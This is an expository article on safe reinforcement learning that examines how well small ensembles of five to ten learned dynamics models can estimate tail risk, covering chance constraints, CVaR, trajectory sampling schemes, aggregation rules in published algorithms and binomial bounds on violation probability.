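# Estimating tail risk from small model ensembles in safe reinforcement learning

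## The safety constraint and the learned models used to check it

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, maps the state of a system (a robot's position and speed, say) to an action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Because trial and error can damage real hardware, model-based RL uses recorded data to learn a model of the dynamics, the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state, and tries out policies in that model. Safe RL adds a constraint on the harm a policy may do. To check the constraint before the policy runs on the real system, engineers have to use the learned model, which may be wrong.

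To account for uncertainty about the true dynamics, researchers commonly train several neural networks, usually five to ten, on the same data and treat them as samples of what those dynamics might be. Whether so few models can support a claim about rare events depends first on what the safety constraint requires.

### Expected cost, chance constraints and CVaR

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c$ for each step and a limit $d$. In the robot-navigation tasks of He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, for instance, the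 robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step that it spends too close to an obstacle. The sum over an episode of $T$ steps is the cost return,

$$C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(x_t,a_t),$$

which varies from episode to episode with the starting state and the noise in the system. The usual constraint limits its average. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the average for a policy $\pi$ and dynamics $f$ as $J_c(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}[C]$, and require $J_c(\pi,f^*)\le d$, where $f^*$ stands for the true dynamics, which nobody knows.

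*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this version's popularity to its close fit with how RL already handles reward, since an algorithm that estimates expected reward can estimate expected cost in the same way. But a limit on the average cost does not limit how often an episode exceeds it. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, put the violation probability at about 50%, "roughly speaking". That figure fits a policy whose average cost equals the limit and whose costs are spread evenly around that average. A policy that has zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the hundredth also averages 25, but it exceeds a limit of 25 only in that one episode, when its cost is 100 times the limit.

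A chance constraint limits the frequency directly:

$$\Pr(C\le d)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of a violation. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place chance constraints between hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft ones, among which they count the expected-cost constraint. It matters what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, while Peng and colleagues require safety at every step of the episode jointly. If a robot is safe at each step with probability 95%, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a violation less than 1% of the time. The constraint above concerns the cost return, so one episode counts once.

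An expected-cost constraint can enforce a chance constraint if its limit is low enough. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(C>d)\le\mathbb{E}[C]/d$, so an average below $\delta d$ is enough. With a limit of $d=25$ and a tolerated probability of $\delta=5\%$, the average would have to stay below 1.25, which rules out many policies that comfortably satisfy the chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a suitable cost function makes the cumulative constraint imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

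The chance constraint has a second form. The quantile at level $\alpha$, which finance calls value-at-risk (VaR), is the level that the cost stays below with probability $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{u:\Pr(C\le u)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Requiring a violation probability of at most 5% is the same as requiring the 95% quantile to be at most $d$. Neither form registers how bad the bad episodes are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does, since it is the average cost in the worst stated fraction of cases. He and colleagues use the standard formula

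$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\left\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-u)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(C-u)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $u$, or zero if it does not. The minimum falls at the quantile, so the formula takes the quantile and adds the average excess over it in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. CVaR is therefore never below the quantile, and a policy that keeps its CVaR within the limit also satisfies the chance constraint.

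He and colleagues trained a policy under a CVaR constraint and compared it with six other methods. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, constrains expected cost, and its robot collided in 4.0% of runs. Their policy had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7% of runs. We would expect this ordering if average cost is a poor measure of tail risk, but the reported spread on both collision rates is 4.9 points, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

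### Two meanings of "95% safe"

So far the only uncertainty has come from randomness in the system itself, such as gusts of wind and sensor noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) calls this aleatoric uncertainty. It would remain even if the dynamics were known exactly. A learned model adds epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true dynamics due to a shortage of data. In principle, enough data would eliminate it. For example, when a drone carries a parcel of unknown weight, the wind causes aleatoric uncertainty because it changes from flight to flight. The parcel's weight causes epistemic uncertainty because it is fixed and further flights would reveal it.

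Bayesian statistics describes epistemic uncertainty with a posterior, a probability distribution over possible dynamics given a prior and the data $D$. Once there is a posterior, "the policy is 95% safe" has two readings. The first pools all the randomness. Draw dynamics from the posterior, run one noisy episode, and ask how often the cost exceeds the limit:

$$\Pr_{f\sim p(f\mid D),\ \text{noise}}(C>d)\le 0.05.$$

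The second averages out the noise within each candidate and asks what share of the plausible dynamics keeps its expected cost within the limit:

$$\Pr_{f\sim p(f\mid D)}\big(J_c(\pi,f)\le d\big)\ge 0.95.$$

For example, suppose that, across the plausible dynamics, a policy's expected episode cost is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 3. The limit is 25 and the tolerated probability is 5%. On the second reading, the true violation probability is 4.8%, the chance that a normal variable lies more than $5/3$ standard deviations above its mean. The 95% quantile is $20+1.645\times3=24.9$, and CVaR at 95% is $20+2.063\times3=26.2$. The policy narrowly passes the chance constraint but would fail a CVaR constraint with the same limit.

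Suppose the costs of single episodes vary around their expected cost with a standard deviation of 4. Variances of independent normal quantities add, so the pooled cost has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and 25 is only one standard deviation above the mean. On the pooled reading, 15.9% of episodes violate the limit, even though the policy has not changed.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose every episode costs 10 in nine tenths of the plausible dynamics, while in the remaining tenth one episode in 25 costs 1,000 and the rest cost 10. The violation probability pooled over all the plausible dynamics is 0.4%, but the expected cost is nearly 50 in a tenth of them, so the policy fails the second test.

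Published methods use different readings of the constraint, and papers seldom state which. Peng and colleagues represent the gap between model and reality by a random term drawn anew at every step, which combines it with the noise. This is convenient, but independent errors partly cancel over an episode, whereas an error in judging the parcel persists until landing. Vignola and colleagues use the second reading. They compute the expected cost separately under each of $M$ sampled dynamics and require every one of these costs to stay within the limit.

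Having few models harms the tail estimate most on the second reading. On the pooled reading, one model can produce thousands of noisy episodes, enough to estimate at least the aleatoric part of the spread (16 of the 25 units of variance in the example). On the second reading, each model contributes a single data point, its expected cost. More episodes only make that point more precise, so with five models the 5% tail has to be estimated from five points.

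### What a probabilistic ensemble computes

The models in question usually form a probabilistic ensemble, the design that Chua and colleagues brought into model-based RL in 2018 with an algorithm called PETS. Each member is a neural network that takes the current state and action and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance for the next state, so that its prediction is a normal distribution rather than a point. With $\Sigma$ for the variances arranged as a diagonal matrix, training minimises

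$$\sum_n(\mu-s_{n+1})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-s_{n+1})+\log\det\Sigma$$

over the recorded transitions. The first term measures the prediction error relative to the stated variance, and the second grows with the variance, so a network cannot lower its loss just by declaring everything uncertain. After training, the variance output approximates the aleatoric noise at each state and action. Far from the data, Chua and colleagues warn, it can take arbitrary values.

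Epistemic uncertainty shows up only in the comparison between members, which in PETS differ because each trains on its own resampled (bootstrap) copy of the data. Take the average of the $M$ predicted distributions. For a single state variable its variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

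where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the members' means. Suppose that five members predict speeds of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second in a familiar situation. Their disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.06. In a situation that the data barely cover they might predict 1.2, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0, and the figure rises to 0.64. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this reading of disagreement as a sign of inaccuracy to mark out the states and actions where it trusts the model. The inference runs safely in one direction only. Members that disagree cannot all be right, but members that agree can all be wrong in the same way.

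To judge a policy, an algorithm simulates trajectories, called particles, through the ensemble members and adds up the trajectories' costs. Each additional member needs its own training run and its own copy of the network weights in memory, and the amount of simulation grows in proportion to the number of members. Estimating one member's expected cost from 100 episodes of 200 steps takes 20,000 network evaluations, so five members take 100,000 and 500 members take ten million. The algorithm repeats these evaluations for every policy the optimiser considers.

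Chua and colleagues "found B=5 sufficient for all our experiments", where $B$ is their symbol for $M$. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) still uses ensembles of five to compare training methods within PETS. But PETS chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, and its benchmark tasks measure reward. The finding that five members are enough for choosing actions by an average is not evidence that five are enough to estimate a 5% tail.

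The theory behind Vignola and colleagues' method gives a sense of what a guarantee can demand. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and ask how many random draws it takes before at least one lies close to the true dynamics everywhere. If a single draw does so with probability at least $p$, then $M$ draws all miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Pushing that below a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ takes

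$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, that is 299 draws. In Vignola and colleagues' bound, $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, so if one variable gives 1%, two give 0.01% and the count rises to about 30,000. They call the bound conservative and report safe policies from far fewer samples. That is encouraging for the policies they tested, but the ensemble still provides no number for how safe those policies are.

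### Why a tail event is harder to learn about than an average

Expected cost is unusually easy to work with because it can be computed exactly from how often a policy visits each state-action pair, by multiplying each frequency by the pair's cost and adding the results. Expected cost is the same whether ten units of cost are spread over ten episodes or all fall in one. When the dynamics are known, the best policy under an expected-cost constraint can be found by solving a linear programme, a routine optimisation problem.

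Whether a policy meets a chance constraint depends on this clustering. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) lists three consequences: the constraint depends on the distribution of costs over entire trajectories, the set of acceptable policies is generally nonconvex (a mixture of two acceptable policies may be unacceptable), and small errors in the model can change whether a policy is judged acceptable by moving probability across the limit. The worked example shows the last effect, since raising the mean from 20 to 20.07, or the standard deviation from 3 to 3.1, pushes the violation probability above 5%. An expected-cost constraint with the same limit of 25 would still be met after either change.

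Their remedy is to carry the remaining safety budget along as part of the state. Let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability of overspending from state $s$ at step $h$ with budget $b$ left. If the policy's action $a$ uses up $w$ of the budget, then

$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',\,b-w,\,h+1),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The equation works backwards from the end of the episode, as Bellman's classic recursion does for expected reward. Since $P$ comes from data, the algorithm uses at each step whichever transition probabilities within a confidence set make overspending most likely. The result, which Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate, is an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for all candidate policies at once, including one selected after looking at the data.

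With this device they prove that the number of sampled transitions needed is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

$$n_S\,n_A\left(\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $n_S$ and $n_A$ count the states and actions, $L=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of an episode when each further step counts for a factor $\gamma$ less, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $\rho$ is the margin, in probability, between the comparison policy and the limit. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do fundamentally better. The first term is the ordinary price of learning about reward, so Lu and Yi conclude that the harder computation does not necessarily bring a higher statistical price. This is a real qualification to the claim that tails are hard. It holds for a finite table of states, with a bounded number of successors for each action and a planner that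 the theorem simply assumes (exact planning is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known). Neural-network models of continuous systems fall outside those conditions.

The experiments also don't show that an expected-cost constraint is easier to learn. In a small synthetic problem with 256 candidate policies, the certificate method returned a policy in all 150 trials at 5,000 samples per state and action, while the expected-cost baseline returned one in 111. But the baseline had to keep the average below $\delta d$, a strict substitute derived from Markov's inequality, which made its problem harder than one with an ordinary expected-cost constraint.

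Because of the second term in the formula, halving the margin quadruples the data required. In another run on the same problem, with a violation limit of 13%, Lu and Yi trained a policy whose true violation probability was 12.6% and tested it on fresh trajectories. For one constraint and 95% confidence, their rule requires $2\log(40)/\rho^2$ test trajectories, where $\rho$ is the margin. Their margin of 0.35 percentage points required 602,267 trajectories, and the policy passed. The rule guards against the worst case, and a normal approximation would have given about 140,000.

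The policy in the worked example is at 4.8%, about 0.2 points below the 5% limit. By the same rule, a margin this small requires about 1.8 million independent draws. Under the second reading of "95% safe", each draw is a complete model of the dynamics.

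## How algorithms turn a few models into one safety estimate

Training 1.8 million models is infeasible, so most algorithms use about five. They simulate the policy in each model, reduce the results to a single number and compare it with the limit. The meaning of that number depends mainly on whether each simulated trajectory uses the same model throughout and on the rule that combines the models' costs.

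### From training data to a pass or fail

Most of these algorithms follow the same outline. They train $M$ members on the recorded data, run $P$ particles through each member and add up the costs along each particle. If $C_{m,p}$ is the cost return of particle $p$ in member $m$, that member's estimate of the expected cost is

$$\hat J_m=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}C_{m,p}.$$

An aggregation rule $A$ then reduces the $M$ estimates to one, and the policy passes if

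$$A(\hat J_1,\dots,\hat J_M)\le d.$$

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple version of this for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without entering hazards. Each network in the ensemble trains on 80% of the data and predicts a single next state rather than a distribution, so one particle per network is enough. A separate classifier, trained on recorded violations, labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe.

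To choose an action, the algorithm generates 500 sequences of eight actions and runs each through every member. It discards any sequence for which at least one member predicts a state labelled unsafe. From the rest it keeps up to 12 with the highest predicted reward, averaged over the members. It fits a normal distribution to these and draws the next 500 sequences from it. After at most eight rounds, the robot executes the first action of the best sequence, and the search starts again. With five members, a single action can take $500\times8\times8\times5=160{,}000$ network evaluations.

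All the members rely on the same classifier. If it labels a hazard as open floor, all five simulated trajectories look safe, and comparing them cannot reveal the error. The estimate also covers only the next eight steps, whereas a constraint on the cost return covers the whole episode.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, an algorithm that looks further ahead. It draws five sets of network weights from an approximate posterior (SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that one training run passes through) and simulates 15 steps with each set. A separate network, the critic, predicts the costs after that. LAMBDA discounts safety costs by a factor of 0.995 per step, so if costs arise evenly over time, the first 15 steps carry $1-0.995^{15}$, or about 7%, of the total weight. The critic supplies the other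 93%. All five models share it, so their predictions of later costs can differ only if their simulations reach different states at step 15.

### One member per trajectory, or a new one at every step

Chua and colleagues describe two trajectory sampling (TS) methods for running a particle through the PETS ensemble. In TS∞, a particle stays with one member throughout. In TS1, it is assigned a randomly chosen member at every step. For the drone with a parcel of unknown weight, each simulated flight keeps one parcel weight under TS∞, while under TS1 the weight can change at every step. Chua and colleagues point out that TS∞ matches the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time.

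Additive errors show how much this matters. Suppose that member $m$ misjudges the cost of every step by the same amount $e_m$, and that these errors have standard deviation $s$ across the members. Over $T$ steps, the standard deviation of the total error is

$$\text{TS}\infty:\;Ts,\qquad\qquad \text{TS1}:\;\sqrt{T}\,s.$$

A particle repeats one error $T$ times under TS∞, while under TS1 it accumulates $T$ independent errors, which partly cancel. Over a 25-step trajectory, the spread of the total error is $25s$ under TS∞ and $5s$ under TS1, so re-picking the member at each step shrinks it fivefold. For the 1,000-step episodes on which As and colleagues test LAMBDA, the factor would be about 32.

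In the earlier example, a policy's expected cost had mean 20 and standard deviation 3 across the plausible dynamics, and the limit was 25. Over 25 steps, that standard deviation corresponds to $s=0.12$. TS∞ reproduces the standard deviation of 3 and therefore the violation probability of 4.8%. TS1 gives a standard deviation of 0.6, so the limit is more than eight standard deviations above the mean and the violation probability is practically zero.

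Noise hides part of this loss. If single episodes also vary with a standard deviation of 4, TS∞ gives the correct pooled figure of 15.9%, while TS1 gives 10.8%. The pooled standard deviation is 5 under TS∞ and 4.04 under TS1, so someone who looked only at that number might not notice that TS1 had removed almost all the epistemic spread.

In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, an early error grows and outweighs later ones, so less of the error averages out. If each deviation grows by 20% per step, re-picking the model at every step shrinks the final deviation after 25 steps by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 5 if the errors simply added up.

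Chua and colleagues found that the choice of propagation scheme affected performance only slightly, much less than the choice of model did. But PETS ranks actions by average reward, and with additive errors TS1 and TS∞ have exactly the same average. The finding therefore cannot justify using either TS1 or distribution sampling for a constraint on the tail. Distribution sampling, another scheme in their comparison, fits a normal distribution to the members' predictions at each step and draws the next state from it, which breaks the link between a particle and its member just as TS1 does.

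### Why more particles do not replace members

Extra particles are cheap, but they all inherit the error of the member that produced them. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of expected cost between members, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of single episodes within a member. If the members are independent draws and each particle keeps its member, the average over all $MP$ particles has variance

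$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2}{MP}.$$

With $\tau=3$, $\sigma=10$ and $M=5$, using 20 particles per member gives a variance of $1.8+1.0=2.8$. Using 1,000 particles per member lowers it to 1.82, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.8. Spreading the original 100 particles over 50 members, two in each, gives $0.18+1.0=1.18$. PETS uses 20 particles in total, which would give 6.8 in this example if they were divided evenly, four per member. Any error that all the members share adds a term that increasing $M$ or $P$ does not reduce.

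Too few particles also inflate the measured disagreement between members. Chua and colleagues note that under TS∞, the variance among particles of the same member is aleatoric and the variance between the members' averages is epistemic. But each average still contains some noise, so the variance between averages is $\tau^2+\sigma^2/P$. With four particles per member it is $9+25=34$, nearly four times the true epistemic variance of 9. To correct for this, one can divide the average within-member variance by $P$ and subtract the result from the variance between averages.

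Without a correction, a rule that selects the worst member partly selects for noise. The largest of five independent normal values lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. If the members' expected costs are known exactly, the worst of five averages $20+1.16\times3=23.5$. With one particle per member, it averages $20+1.16\times10.4=32.1$. A policy that keeps its expected cost within the limit of 25 in 95% of the plausible dynamics would then usually be rejected. LAMBDA takes the largest of five values that each come from a single simulated sequence. The noise in those sequences determines how much this inflates its estimate, and the added caution does not reflect uncertainty about the dynamics.

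### What tail level each rule implies

Suppose that enough particles have removed the noise, and that five members put a policy's expected cost at 16, 19, 20, 21 and 24. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation, with the usual division by $M-1$, is 2.9. The aggregation rules give quite different numbers:

| Rule | Estimate | Share of plausible dynamics at or below the estimate |
|---|---|---|
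| Mean | 20.0 | About half, if the distribution is symmetric |
| Worst member | 24.0 | 83% on average over repeated draws of five |
| Mean + 1.645 standard deviations | 24.8 | 95%, if the distribution is normal and the mean and spread are exact |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 25.8 | 97.7%, on the same conditions |
| Mean + 4.36 standard deviations | 32.7 | At least 95% for any distribution, if the mean and spread are exact |
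| CVaR at 50% over the members | 22.0 | 79%, if the distribution is normal and the CVaR exact |
| 95% quantile or CVaR at 95% over the members | 24.0 | The same as for the worst member |

With a limit of 25, the policy passes under the mean and the worst member but fails if the rule adds two standard deviations.

If the five members are independent draws from the posterior, the true dynamics count as a sixth draw, and each of the six is equally likely to have the highest cost. The true cost therefore exceeds the worst of the five with probability 1/6, which gives the worst member its 83% figure. With $M$ members the average level is $M/(M+1)$, so ten members give 91%, and reaching 95% takes 19. The level depends on the size of the ensemble, not on the engineer's intended tolerance. Vignola and colleagues' requirement that every sampled model meet the limit is also a worst-member rule.

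Adding $k$ times the spread to the mean lets the engineer choose a level, but the $k$ required depends on what is assumed about the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, $k=1.645$ corresponds to 95%. Without any assumption about shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of the distribution lies above the estimate, so 95% requires $k=\sqrt{19}\approx4.36$. With five members, $k=2$ is always at least as strict as the worst-member rule, because no value in a set of five can lie more than two standard deviations above the set's mean.

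At high levels, a quantile or CVaR over five members is the largest value, although either seems to avoid the assumption. Each member carries 20% of the weight, so this holds for any quantile above the 80% level. It also holds for CVaR at 80% or above, because the worst fraction it averages over fits inside one member. Changing the level from 95% to 99% would therefore not change either estimate. The 95% quantile first differs from the maximum with 20 members, and the 95% CVaR with 21.

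Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compute the tail over particles instead. Their algorithm, CARL, pools the particles from a PETS ensemble and scores each plan by the predicted rewards of the worst half, a fraction they chose heuristically. Applied to costs, this would be CVaR at 50%. For the example with a mean of 20 and a pooled standard deviation of 5, CVaR is 24.0 at 50% and 30.3 at 95%. With a limit of 25, a policy with these costs would meet the limit at 50% but exceed it by 5.3 at 95%.

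Pooling provides enough particles to compute a fine-grained tail, but it does not add models to the ensemble. If dynamics with a posterior probability of 2% cause a crash, an ensemble of five gives them either no weight or at least 20%.

CARL can also lose persistent uncertainty before estimating the tail. It first trains in simulated environments that differ in some hidden property, such as pole length, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. A network trained on all these environments together can treat the differences between them as noise and include them in its predicted variance. Each particle then draws fresh noise at every step, as if the pole kept changing length while it fell. Much of the uncertainty about length would then average out, even if each particle stayed with one ensemble member.

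Another version of CARL penalises a plan in proportion to the members' average predicted probability of a catastrophe. That average is 20% when one of five members predicts a certain crash and the other four predict none, and also when all five predict a 20% chance. The plan gets the same penalty in both cases, although it is safe under four of the five models in the first and risky under all five in the second.

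### Choosing the worst member once or at every step

An algorithm can add up each member's costs and take the highest total, or it can take the highest cost at each step and add those up. If five members each predict one collision, all at different steps, and each collision has a cost of 1, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 5.

Liu and colleagues use the stepwise version,

$$\sum_t\beta^t\max_m c\big(s_{t+1}^{(m)}\big),$$

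where $s_{t+1}^{(m)}$ is the state that member $m$ predicts and $\beta=0.4$ discounts later costs. Because they accept only plans with no predicted violation, the order of the two operations does not affect which plans pass. Both versions are zero only when every member predicts zero violations. The order does affect the ranking when no plan passes. The heavy discount then favours plans that postpone the trouble, since a violation at the eighth step counts for less than 0.2% of one at the first.

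With a positive cost limit, the order would matter more. Suppose the members' errors are independent between steps, again with standard deviation $s$ per step. Over 25 steps, the worst total exceeds the mean by an average of $5.8s$, and the sum of the stepwise maxima exceeds it by an average of $29s$. Worst-case re-picking therefore overstates an error that varies between steps. When the errors persist, as with the parcel's weight, both excesses average $29s$ because the same member is worst at every step, and random re-picking understates the error.

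Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, avoid adding up costs altogether. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that is positive at the starting state and negative in every unsafe state. If the policy always leads from a state with $h\ge0$ to another such state, it can never reach an unsafe one. CRABS checks this condition against the mean predictions $\mu_m$ of five members:

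$$\min_m h\big(\mu_m(s,\pi(s))\big)\ge0\quad\text{whenever }h(s)\ge0.$$

The argument requires a set of predictions that contains the true next state. Five points in a continuous space almost never include it, so the check is valid only if $h$ is at least as high at the true next state as at the worst of the five predictions. Luo and Ma call the five means a coarse approximation and do not claim a formal guarantee. CRABS had no violations during training on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with four runs each and two to four state variables per task. Luo and Ma report that in higher dimensions it becomes harder to learn a model that is accurate and well calibrated, even on familiar data.

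*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) also requires every member to pass, but its algorithm, X-MPSC, uses the members' predicted variances too. It builds a tube around each member's planned trajectory, consisting of an ellipsoid of possible states at every step. Every ellipsoid from all five members must lie within the state limits. For an upper limit on one state variable, the algorithm checks that the predicted mean plus the half-width of the ellipsoid stays below the limit.

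After one step, the half-width is defined as one predicted standard deviation. If the noise is normal, the state stays below that margin 84% of the time. Later ellipsoids are more conservative because the formula that combines them adds their widths, whereas independent noise adds variances. In the simplest case (one variable, and deviations that neither grow nor shrink), the half-width after nine steps is nine one-step standard deviations, but independent noise would give the state a standard deviation of only three times the one-step value. The margin has therefore grown from one standard deviation of the state to three. This tail level changes along the plan, and no parameter of the algorithm sets it explicitly.

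When X-MPSC finds no plan that satisfies every member, it follows the rest of its previous plan. This happened at no more than 2% of steps in most experiments, but at about 39% in the worst case, on a two-jointed arm.

### How the published algorithms compare

| Algorithm | Source | Models | Aggregation rule | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | Chua and colleagues | 5 | Mean over all particles | None (it maximises expected reward) |
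| Robust cross-entropy method | Liu and colleagues | 4 or 5 | Worst member at each step | No predicted violation in the next 8 steps |
| LAMBDA | As and colleagues | 5 | Largest of the five cost estimates | Expected episode cost of at most 25 |
| CRABS | Luo and Ma | 5 | Worst of the five predicted next states | Certificate non-negative after every step |
| X-MPSC | Gronauer and colleagues | 5 | Every member must pass | All predicted states within the limits |

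None of the four safety algorithms calculates how many models it would need for a given tolerated violation probability. Their experiments test whether the resulting policies behave well, not whether the estimates are accurate.

LAMBDA's policies met the limit of 25 on all six benchmark tasks, with average episode costs between 9.1 and 23.1. These averages over evaluation episodes don't show how often a single episode exceeded 25. As and colleagues also report that LAMBDA found safer policies with higher reward than a version that averages the five models. This comparison cannot separate the effect of pessimism about cost from that of optimism about reward, because the averaging version drops both the worst-member rule for cost and LAMBDA's use of the largest of the five reward estimates to encourage exploration.

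The evidence from Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. In the first 10,000 training steps on their easiest task, their method caused 16 violations, while a planner that subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation caused 184. Both planners used the same dynamics models and trajectory sampling, but their method discarded unsafe plans instead of penalising them. The result therefore supports discarding unsafe plans, but it does not test how the method combines the ensemble members.

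The papers offer little justification for the number of ensemble members. Chua and colleagues remark only that five sufficed in their experiments. Liu and colleagues use four for one type of robot and five for another without explaining why, and neither As and colleagues nor Luo and Ma give a reason for their choice. Gronauer and colleagues tested different ensemble sizes on a pendulum task. They ran 54 combinations of settings, five times each, and found that larger ensembles led to fewer violations on average.

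We would expect this result even if the extra members did not improve the risk estimate, because when an action has to pass under every member, adding a member can only remove actions from the acceptable set. Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that a single deviating member can impose a wrong constraint and that larger ensembles make the controller more conservative. Under such a rule, $M$ sets the degree of caution as well as the sample size. Going from five members to ten raises the average level from 83% to 91%, so an experiment that varies $M$ changes both the level being estimated and the precision of the estimate. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of members, which favors a small $M$. To keep planning feasible, Gronauer and colleagues also limit their networks to 20 neurons per hidden layer.

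An algorithm may also use fewer networks than it trains. Some implementations rank the trained networks by prediction error on held-out data and keep only the best, called elites. (In the cross-entropy method, the search procedure in PETS and in Liu and colleagues' algorithm, the elites are the best action sequences.) Suppose an implementation trains seven networks and keeps five. If the ranking is unrelated to predicted cost, the five are in effect a random sample, and the average level of the worst-member rule is 83% rather than the 88% it would be with all seven.

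But the ranking may well be related to cost. If a held-out set of 1,000 transitions includes two near-collisions and 998 transitions from routine driving, the routine ones will usually determine the ranking. The algorithm could then discard the only network that predicts a collision, before computing any cost, because that network fits routine driving slightly worse than the others.

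## What five or ten draws reveal about a quantile or a violation probability

Discarding networks by their average prediction error can make an ensemble an unfair sample of the plausible dynamics. Suppose instead that the members are independent draws from the correct posterior, and that the engineer fixed the policy before training them and used enough particles to remove the noise from each member's expected cost. Real ensembles fall short of this because their members share errors and an optimiser usually picks the policy using the same models. But if a limit appears even in this best case, poor training cannot explain it.

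### Counting the members that violate the limit

Let $p$ be the policy's risk, meaning the posterior probability of dynamics under which its expected cost exceeds the limit $d$. Each member violates the limit with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the number $K$ of violating members has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{M}{k}p^k(1-p)^{M-k}.$$

The obvious estimate of the risk is $K/M$, which can only change in steps of $1/M$, or 20% with five members. If the true risk is exactly 5%, then 77% of ensembles of five contain no violation, 20% contain one and 2% contain more. The estimate is therefore either zero or at least four times the true risk. It is correct on average over many ensembles, but that is little help to an engineer who has only one.

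An ensemble needs at least twenty members to give an estimate of exactly 5%. Even when the true violation probability $p$ is 5%, only 38% of twenty-member ensembles give that estimate. With $M$ members, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. At $p = 5\%$, this is 9.7 percentage points for five members, and reducing it to one point takes 475 members.

If the constraint pools the noise with the uncertainty about the dynamics, each ensemble member contributes a frequency of violations instead of a yes or no. The estimated violation probability is then no longer limited to multiples of $1/M$, but it still relies on only $M$ draws of the dynamics.

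### What a clean result rules out

A policy that an engineer would consider deploying will often stay within the limit under every ensemble member. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the tolerance is 5%, a policy with a 20% risk of violation still passes under all $M$ members with probability $0.8^M$, which is 33% for five members and 11% for ten.

To turn a clean result into a bound, find the risk at which it would have a probability of only 5%:

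$$(1-p)^M=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/M}.$$

If no ensemble member shows a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is 45% for five members and 26% for ten. Any higher risk would produce at least one violation in more than 95% of ensembles of that size. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. In their example, a cancer drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence. Carter and Woolson consider this enough to justify further testing, but warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

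The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates the 95% bound as $3/M$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. For five members, the rule gives 60% instead of the exact 45%.

Without further assumptions, no method can improve on the exact bound. Suppose that 45% of the plausible dynamics lead to a crash and that the policy has a cost of 10 under the rest. Then about one ensemble of five in 20 contains no crash, and its five costs match those of a perfectly safe policy. The bound also ignores how far the members' costs lie below the limit. If the limit is 25, five costs near 6 look more reassuring than five near 24, but using that distance to tighten the bound requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

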